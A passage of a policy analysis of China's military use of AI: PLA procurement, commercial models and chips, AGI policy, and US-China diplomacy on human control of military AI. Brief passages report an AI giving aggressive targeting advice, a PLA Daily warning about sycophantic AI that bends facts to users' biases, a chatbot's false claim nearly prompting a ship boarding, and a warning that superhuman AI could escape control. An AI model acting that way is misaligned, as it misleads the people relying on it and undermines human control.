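Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA particularly emphasizes countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could sink many of the ships carrying an invasion force to Taiwan. The PLA therefore has good reason to want better submarine detection even if its ambitions are only regional.

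Submarine detection is also the request that matters most for worldwide dominance, because America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack depends heavily on its missile submarines. Some of the requests were for data on oceans far from China, including a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellites to measure sea height and temperature. Such data could help China hunt submarines, but it could also help China hide its own submarines or forecast the weather. Finding every American missile submarine at once would take much more than this data.

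Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. If they are right, the PLA could start testing AGI-based software within months of getting access to AGI, much faster than it could build ships. But before a prototype became a working part of the army, units would have to trust it, train with it and connect it to their weapons.

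A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked, or that soldiers now use it. The study covers only public documents and found no requests for major weapons systems among them. The most ambitious projects are probably secret, so their absence from these documents is poor evidence that they don't exist.

The data also has problems. The researchers included some requests that might not involve AI, and they didn't count how many fell into each category, so the emphasis on American strengths is their judgement rather than a measurement. The notices are no longer online, which makes the findings harder to check. Still, thousands of detailed requests are strong evidence that the PLA means what it says about adopting AI.

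### Who supplies the PLA

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop much of the technology that intelligentized warfare needs. Military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian companies and universities serve military needs, gives the PLA other sources. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007 and Xi made it central to his defence plans. Beijing now uses the name less often in public, but the aim seems not to have changed. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese report on the July session, Xi told central ministries and local governments to give the PLA strong support, and said that military modernisation requires a more integrated national strategic system.

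In an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at who wins the contracts. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. After combining subsidiaries with their parent organisations, they researched the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts.

Established defence suppliers still win the most contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and the state-owned companies with the most contracts included China Electronics Technology Group and the arms maker Norinco. The top 25 winners, under 2% of all winners, received 23% of all contracts.

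However, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. That is only about three each, so the PLA seems to buy much more from each of a few older suppliers. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and many advertise products with both civilian and military uses. Some probably have undisclosed state ties, so the true private share may be smaller.

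The public contracts are tiny compared with China's military budget. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract. The total is less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon estimates China spent on its armed forces over a similar period. The PLA's total spending on AI must be far larger, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, which suggests growth.

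These findings are evidence that the PLA would get access to AGI if a Chinese company built it. They also mean that the number of military suppliers is a poor measure of China's military ambition, since an AI company can sell the same image-recognition software to a port and a missile brigade. The United States has not sanctioned most of the newer vendors and research institutions in the study, and would find it hard to restrict them all without also stopping harmless trade and research.

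### Commercial models and chips

The PLA has been quick to try commercial language models, especially those of DeepSeek, a private company that lets anyone download its models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period. Private companies won most of the contracts. Dozens is a small number for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day, but many military uses would never appear there.

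Reuters found a dozen such tenders in its review of papers, patents and procurement records, compared with one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Its report, which BusinessWorld republished in October 2025, also describes a Norinco vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the speed alone wouldn't show whether the assessments were any good.

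DeepSeek appeals to the PLA partly because it runs on Chinese chips. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA researchers say it needs less computing power than rival models, which would make it useful on drones and ships that lose contact with headquarters. The researchers also present it as a way to depend less on the West. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors.

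The PLA still uses American chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defence ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100, which Washington banned from export to China in 2022. Only 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the A100s may have reached China before the ban. An Nvidia spokesman said China already had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for small models on drones. It is much less plausible for building AGI, where American chip limits probably hurt China most.

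Chinese military researchers also use American models to train their own. In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 papers and patents about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to the report, republished by Aaj News as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could work entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to fit a target-recognition model onto battlefield hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

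Distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, so it wouldn't give the PLA everything an American AGI could do. It could still give China useful military tools based on an American breakthrough. The two countries' armed forces may therefore be closer in capability than their best AI models are.

### Commanders and machines

The PLA's official position is that people should make the final decisions in war. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) examined how PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, writes about this. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 on AI, command or party control.

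Lim searched the full text of articles for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted those that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, with phrases such as "the commander decides". The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

Most of that increase probably comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, while the share of them that insisted on human authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. The keyword method also can't reliably distinguish articles that endorse human control from those that only describe it. The counts are still good evidence that the PLA has repeated this message for years while becoming more enthusiastic about AI, but they can't show whether officers believe it or would follow it in a war.

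Xi has purged most of the senior commanders he appointed in 2022, and by August 2026 he had not replaced them, although the party's Central Committee could have done so in a single meeting. Meanwhile, he has been urging the PLA to adopt AI. Lim suspects that Xi is doing all this because he distrusts his officers, and suggests that he may be counting on machines to make up for the experience he has removed.

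Others have made parts of this argument. The CSET researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese leaders may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that AI could help overcome disloyalty. If Xi could run a war with fewer officers, fewer people could warn him against it or refuse to take part. Amodei worries that AI could remove this limit on autocrats.

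The theory is plausible but hard to prove. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all built AI systems to help commanders, without a purge to prompt them. The PLA requests that CSET studied came out before Xi removed most of the commission's members, so they weren't a response to the latest purges. But Chinese leaders had complained about the quality of PLA officers long before then.

Even if Xi wants to rely on machines, his purges could make them less reliable. An AI that learned from the reports of frightened officers would repeat their exaggerations and make them look objective. Lim found that PLA Daily discusses bad data and false reporting, but never suggests that fear of a purge could corrupt the data that military AI uses. The newspaper could hardly publish that, since doing so would amount to blaming Xi.

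Systems that learn mainly from sensor data, such as sonar or satellite images, would have much less of this problem. The PLA could therefore become very good at finding American ships while remaining badly informed about its own troops. That would be dangerous because Xi might have accurate information about the targets but overestimate the force that had to attack them.

AI could also make reporting more honest in some cases. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao 2026), an October article in the PLA Daily, describes a Rocket Force brigade that trains against an AI-controlled enemy. The brigade's earlier simulations had felt like video games. In the new system, the movements of real troops and equipment appear in a virtual battle. Software records which teams were slow or badly coordinated, whereas the brigade used to score its exercises partly on impressions. This would make it harder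 for an officer to hide a slow response, but the article is meant to show the PLA in a good light and gives no figures on whether the training works.

### What PLA writers expect from AGI

PLA authors have begun to write about AGI as well as today's systems. In January 2025, PLA Daily published an essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, which a LessWrong user translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military awards.

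People who teach China's future commanders are therefore already considering how AGI could change war, and the editors of the military's newspaper think the subject is worth discussing in public. But an essay by two professors isn't a plan, and under Doshi's method it would rank well below a speech by Xi. Xi's instructions in July were about unmanned and intelligent technologies, with no public mention of AGI. Most of the procurement requests are also for narrow tools that could work with the AI of 2023 and 2024.

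Some PLA writers expect large rewards for whoever masters AI first. In a commentary published with the Rocket Force article, Zhang argued that in every military revolution, whoever masters a new technology first gains the initiative, and that making better use of AI will be key to winning future wars. A similar belief led players in RAND's war games to favour riskier policies. If Chinese leaders share Zhang's view, they may fear an American lead in AGI even more than they hope for one of their own.

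History only partly supports this view. China got nuclear weapons long after the United States and still deterred it. Zhang is also trying to persuade soldiers to learn a new tool, which is a good reason to make the rewards sound large. A call to train harder is not evidence that Beijing expects AGI to bring it victory over the United States.

### Doubts inside China

Chinese defence experts often express less confidence than the official articles do. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* describes their worries about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, about its high-end sensors, and about weak standards and testing. They also doubt that the PLA can protect its networks, keep its communications working in an intense war, or build AI that people can trust. These problems are especially serious for a doctrine that depends on connecting every sensor and weapon.

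The PLA's lack of recent combat makes the data problem worse. The PLA can collect plenty of sonar recordings and satellite images in peacetime, but it has almost no records of how its own units perform under fire. PLA Daily articles that Lim found warn that a model with skewed training data could aim at secondary targets, and that narrow tests produce systems with "high score, low ability". Simulations can help, but an AI that learned to defeat a simulated American navy might rely on tactics that work only because of errors in the simulation.

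This is a reason to be careful with reports of impressive tests. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that a Chinese system made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. The 90% in the headline is how accurately the system identified relevant information, not the share of battles it won. A system that decides faster could still make a disastrous decision, such as landing on the wrong beach.

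DeepSeek has critics in the PLA too. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found its R1 model too large for small drones and who complained that another DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous advice, including overly aggressive choices of target. Others worry that enemies could manipulate openly available models, or that soldiers wouldn't know who was responsible for a lethal mistake. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu Zhen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily warned of a "severe threat" from AI that changes the facts to fit its user's biases. Such AI could make the problem worse for a leader whose generals already flatter him too much.

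These doubts make it less likely that the PLA would quickly give AI control of a war. They are weaker evidence of restraint in the long run, because most are about whether the technology works. An AGI that could test its own plans, clean up bad data and explain its reasoning might remove many of these doubts. The experts would then have fewer reasons for caution, even if their views about war hadn't changed.

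The PLA's use of AI could also make crises harder for foreign governments to manage. The PLA wants AI to analyze world events from news and other open sources, and Probasco and colleagues point out that the United States might then have to find new ways to send clear signals in a crisis. A Chinese model might classify an American statement as a threat when it was meant to calm Beijing. Nouwens also thinks AI-enabled command would raise the risk of escalation, because outsiders wouldn't know how the PLA was making decisions or what data it was using.

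### Parity, regional superiority or dominance?

China will almost certainly put advanced AI to military use. The United States is doing the same, so this can't show that China wants to dominate anyone. The PLA's AI projects would be useful for several different aims:

| AI project | Defending China | Winning a war over Taiwan | Seeking worldwide dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking ships | Warn of an approaching fleet | Target American ships coming to help | Track navies in distant oceans |
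| Finding submarines | Protect Chinese ports and submarines | Find attack submarines near the island | Threaten America's nuclear retaliation |
| Tracking satellites | Hide forces when satellites pass over | Disrupt American targeting | Control rivals' access to space |
| Making and detecting deepfakes | Detect foreign fakes | Weaken Taiwanese morale | Divide American alliances |

The evidence fits the first two aims best. The emphasis on ships, submarines and satellites is what one would expect if China were preparing to fight the United States near its own territory. To use the same tools for worldwide dominance, China would also need sensors, bases and weapons across much of the world, which it mostly lacks.

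Statements about the long-term goal are less clear. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related publications for RAND, also take the mid-century goal to be matching or exceeding the American military. Those two outcomes would have very different consequences for other countries. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, described the goal as standing "neck and neck" with the United States, according to the headline of an August 2026 South China Morning Post article listed by the Hoover Institution (2026). But Zhou no longer speaks for the PLA, and China might still seek superiority after reaching parity.

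In the short term, the PLA seems to be focusing on where AI could help most. *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Military Times, 2026) cites analysts who don't think the PLA expects to dominate the technology quickly or catch up with the United States soon. One recent project is software to cover blind spots in a frigate's air defences, which is useful but hardly revolutionary. This caution could easily reflect what AI can do today. If the PLA is making selective bets because it is behind, it might make much larger ones if Chinese companies took the lead.

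Evidence of wider ambitions would have to come from projects that make little sense for a war near China, such as AI to supply large forces on other continents. A serious effort to track American missile submarines across whole oceans would be more worrying, especially if China was also building a missile shield and far more nuclear weapons than it needed to retaliate. None of the public requests that CSET describes comes close to this, but China would probably keep such a programme secret.

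## China's civilian AI policy and its diplomacy on military AI

Civilian policy offers another clue to what Chinese leaders expect from AI. So far Beijing has put more effort into getting ordinary businesses to use AI than into backing the few labs closest to AGI, and in 2026 it kept hundreds of thousands of American AI chips out of mainland China. If Chinese leaders thought AI would bring them military dominance, they would probably concentrate money and computing power on those labs and hesitate to let foreigners download their models.

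### Spreading AI through the economy

AI Plus is China's main civilian AI policy. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), instructed provinces and ministries to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its examples include crop breeding, factory software, school lessons and care for the elderly.

The cabinet's headline targets are adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. These targets are less demanding than they sound, because the devices include AI-equipped phones and computers. People could partly meet them just by replacing their old phones.

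None of the six fields in AI Plus is military, although the cabinet also wants to use AI in policing and in "maintaining and shaping national security". AI Plus is weak evidence about China's military aims, since the cabinet does not command the PLA. It is better evidence that Beijing expects AI to benefit China mainly through economic growth.

Wide adoption could still affect the balance of power. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, which were not always the ones that invented it. If AI follows this pattern, China could reach AGI after the United States and still gain more from it. But Ding doubts that China is good at spreading new technology, and a government target won't necessarily change that.

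### What the Five-Year Plan means by general AI

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. These plans influence budgets and officials' careers, so a new goal in one matters. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

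That clause is the only one in the plan's section on models and algorithms that mentions general AI. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but thinks the word "exploring" shows that Beijing isn't yet convinced that current methods will lead to AGI. The government uses much stronger language about technological self-reliance, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

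It is also unclear whether the clause is about AGI, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one user pointed out that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than those earlier documents because it usually affects who gets promoted.

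*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, finds that the plan mostly continues AI Plus, with some phrases copied almost word for word. The only specific AI risks that the government names in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably have named more serious risks. Some people at the same meetings did, including Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control.

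The plan also prioritizes the PLA's move towards intelligentized warfare, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Chinese leaders evidently see no conflict between using AI for economic growth and for war.

### Spending

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China's total capital spending on AI that year would be 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion), more than half of it from the government. The American figure is about seven times as large, but it is for a later year and may not count the same things.

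Beijing's dedicated AI funds are also modest for a country of China's size. A national AI investment fund that started in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Alibaba alone has promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

China's low spending may partly reflect constraints rather than low ambition, since Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips and their investors have less money to risk. But a government that wanted AGI badly could make up some of the difference from the state budget, as China has done for high-speed rail and semiconductors. Beijing has not done so on anything like the American scale, which suggests that its leaders don't see the next few years as a contest they must win at any price.

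### The H200 chips

Beijing's response to Washington's offer of more computing power may be the best test of how urgently it wants AGI. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip for training and running AI models. It is about six times as powerful as the best chip previously allowed. American rules that took effect in January required buyers to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes.

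China then blocked the chips itself, telling customs officials to keep them out, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. Another Reuters report that month, republished by LexisNexis, said the government was trying to balance demand for AI chips against the needs of China's own chip industry. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* reported that Beijing planned to bar the military, government agencies and state-owned companies from using the H200, even if it let private companies buy some.

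By August, Beijing had relented slightly. Goel (2026) reported in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips because the government wanted leading developers to keep up with the Americans. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their other H200s outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China. About 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

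President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would take almost ten months on 10,000 H200 chips, or about five days on 600,000 if engineers could make so many chips work together. These rough estimates assume that an H200, which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, manages 40% of that in practice.

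Chinese leaders' refusal to let in the Nvidia chips is good evidence that in 2026 they cared more about self-reliance than about a quick gain in AI. Had they believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, they would have had a very strong reason to accept the chips. The refusal was also a sacrifice, because most Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for training.

But the refusal is also consistent with Beijing expecting a longer race. Washington could cut off the supply of chips at any time, so a government that expected the race to last ten years might accept a slower start in return for a supply that nobody could cut off. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, though American rules are making this harder. And Beijing let some chips in once its best labs needed them, which suggests it won't let those labs fall too far behind.

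### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in a 2025 article for The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. They also found no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use the fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

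Others also distinguish what the government wants from what parts of the country want. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that AGI isn't the goal of China's policymakers, but that the military has long sought to use AI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected Chinese planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces, a different ambition from Silicon Valley's.

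The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that China is pursuing frontier research and wide adoption together, as parts of one strategy. On this view, AI Plus, the government's push for adoption, would not be evidence against a race to AGI. The article traces official interest in AGI to the 2017 national AI plan, which listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research topics. Beijing and several provinces started their own AGI programmes from 2020.

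The claim that AGI is already central to the strategy seems too strong. Part of the argument for it depends on translating the ambiguous Chinese term as AGI every time it appears. The Jamestown Foundation also describes AI Plus as containing targets linked to AGI, but the numerical targets are for devices and agents, and the cabinet's instructions on models are to explore several technical paths, with no mention of AGI.

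The evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI is much clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Such statements help attract investors and engineers, but these companies have also built some of the world's best models.

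The state supports some of this work directly. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with government backing, aims to develop AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has urged Beijing to give AGI the priority that Mao gave to nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. He has had to keep making this case, which suggests that the government had not accepted it. Zhu also doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, so by supporting the institute, the state is backing a different approach from that of American labs.

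In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, and three years later the term appeared in the Five-Year Plan. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and finds that none is enough on its own. It describes the Chinese approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

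That mixed verdict fits the evidence best. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with some state help. Their work alone could look like a race, but the government mostly wants something else from AI, and the cabinet's instructions set out an industrial policy.

The government could change its mind quickly. Trivium China notes that AI agents had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the Five-Year Plan. If Beijing is holding back because it doubts that AGI is near, a convincing demonstration by an American lab might end its doubts. If the reason is a shortage of chips, it might speed up once Chinese factories can make enough.

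### Using a power that nobody planned for

A state that does not expect AI to give it decisive power may still use that power once it has it. Leaders base technology policy on what they expect a technology to do, but they decide whether to go to war based on what their forces can do at the time, and the reasons an earlier government had for funding the research need not affect that decision. China built its huge shipbuilding industry largely to export merchant ships, and that industry could now help supply an invasion fleet.

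Civilian AI is easier to turn to military use than most technologies, as the PLA's quick adoption of DeepSeek's commercial models showed. If AI Plus succeeds, China will also have data centres, robot factories and millions of people who know how to work with AI. A future leader who wanted military superiority could redirect them much faster than Xi could create them today.

The lack of a race is therefore only weak evidence about what China would do with AGI. It is more useful for judging the years before AGI, because a government that doesn't expect the first AGI to decide everything has less reason to launch a preventive attack.

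### What China says it would ban

In a December 2021 position paper, China called on countries, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and to keep weapons under human control. The paper is the closest China has come to renouncing the use of AI for military dominance.

The promise covers only an absolute advantage, so a country could seek enough of an advantage to take Taiwan and say that it was not absolute. China also addressed the paper to other countries as much as to itself, and in 2021 the United States was closest to an absolute advantage.

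China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable:

- they carry enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill without regard to conditions or targets
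- they learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected

Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features. If the ban covers only weapons that have all five, adding a working off-switch is enough to make a weapon legal. A swarm of drones that picked its own targets over Taiwan would then be acceptable as long as an operator could call it back. China accepts highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time, and those weapons would be the most useful to it.

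A ban this narrow would cover almost no weapons that a state seeking dominance would want. The narrow definition still has some value, because a weapon that nobody can stop would be especially dangerous in a crisis, and other countries have had trouble agreeing on any definition at all.

### Votes and summits

China has usually withheld support when other governments have proposed more specific rules. In November 2023, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons and asking the secretary-general for a report. China abstained. It prefers to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any major military power can block a treaty.

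China has acted similarly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined about 60 countries in a general call for responsible use. It did not endorse the more detailed *Blueprint for Action* at the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles, but China and the United States did not. China has also not joined a separate American-led declaration on military AI.

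China's motives for these decisions are unclear. It may want to keep its military options open, or it may dislike rules that American allies drafted. The United States also refused to sign in Spain, so refusal doesn't indicate an unusual wish for dominance. Still, China has supported principles more readily than it has accepted details that could limit the PLA.

### A world organisation for AI

China has been more active on rules for civilian AI than for military AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang followed it with an action plan in July 2025. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, which gives developing countries more influence than at meetings of rich democracies. In the 2023 initiative, China also asked major powers to be prudent about military AI, but it did not propose limits or inspections.

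Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi launched it in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month. Goel cites a Reuters report that the United States was preparing to warn other countries that joining China's framework could exclude them from an American one.

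This looks more like a contest for markets and influence than preparation for conquest. China gains goodwill by giving away models and training foreign engineers, and it gains a say over technical standards. But Goel adds that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its best models. Doing so would be a sign that it had begun to treat frontier AI as a strategic asset.

A country that is behind in AI also gives up less by calling for restraint. Rules that slowed the most advanced labs would mostly slow American ones, and Beijing could expect Washington to refuse them. On 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but he would have made the same appeal if he had only wanted to restrain a stronger rival.

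### Human control of nuclear weapons

China and the United States reached their most specific understanding on military AI on 16 November 2024, when Xi met President Biden in Lima. The two leaders affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

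The understanding covers only the final decision, so AI could still analyse a warning of an incoming attack, recommend a response and choose the targets. If China launched its missiles on warning, a leader with only minutes to accept or reject a computer's advice would formally be in control but might have little real choice.

Nobody can check whether either country is keeping its promise to leave nuclear weapons under human control, because the software is secret and engineers could change it without outsiders noticing. Xi probably gives up little by making the promise, since he distrusts his own generals so much that he is unlikely to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. He would give up more if China feared an attack that killed its leaders, because an automatic system could then guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that reason.

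### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CNAS, he and Xi discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The main public result was a broader commitment to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by this phrase. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented the phrase as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

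In September Xi went to Washington, where he urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. Each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which match closely on AI. The two sides would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

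The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The Chinese account of the agreement uses "AI" throughout. The American term does not show that the two countries agreed on how to handle superintelligence in the strict sense.

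A near-accident may explain why the incident channel appealed to both sides. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retells a CNN report from 18 September about the war with Iran. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report contained a false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Two days after the story appeared, Chinese and American officials held eight hours of talks in New York. Wang infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one.

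Wang also notes that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide that an incident was a serious threat to national security, and that China had not clearly said who would answer the hotline on its end. A hotline is useful only if officials answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

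Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

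China described the understanding differently. It said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That principle applies to AI in general, and Xi was already using it in September. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a plan that might eventually include military AI.

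Bessent's version would be a large commitment if the two countries took it literally. Warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. A rule that people must take part in every military decision would ban these guns, and neither navy is likely to give them up. If "involved" only means that a person switches the system on, the agreement would change almost nothing. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

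Outsiders could learn more from some of China's commitments so far than from others. In the table, "costly" means that keeping the commitment would deny China something that a state seeking dominance would want.

| Commitment | Written? | Verifiable? | Costly to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI (2021) | Yes, in a Chinese position paper | No | Yes if taken broadly, but China can define "absolute" |
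| To ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons (2018, defined in 2022) | Yes, but as a proposal for a treaty | Hardly, because software can change how a weapon behaves | No |
| To use military AI responsibly (The Hague, 2023) | Yes, but not binding | No | No |
| To keep nuclear decisions under human control (2024) | Yes, in each side's account | No | Slightly |
| To hold an AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, in matching accounts | Yes, since outsiders can see whether officials meet | No |
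| To set up an incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in matching accounts | Partly, since its use may be secret | Only if China reports embarrassing failures |
| To involve people in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Only the general principle of human control | No | Possibly, depending on what "involved" means |

The incident channel could be valuable even though it does not limit anyone's weapons. If the senior analyst had missed the error, a call might have stopped the operation against the cargo ship. Even countries that want dominance would prefer not to start a war over a chatbot's mistake, so China's use of the channel would be evidence of caution but would not show whether it seeks dominance.

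## How analysts weigh stated policy against hidden strategy

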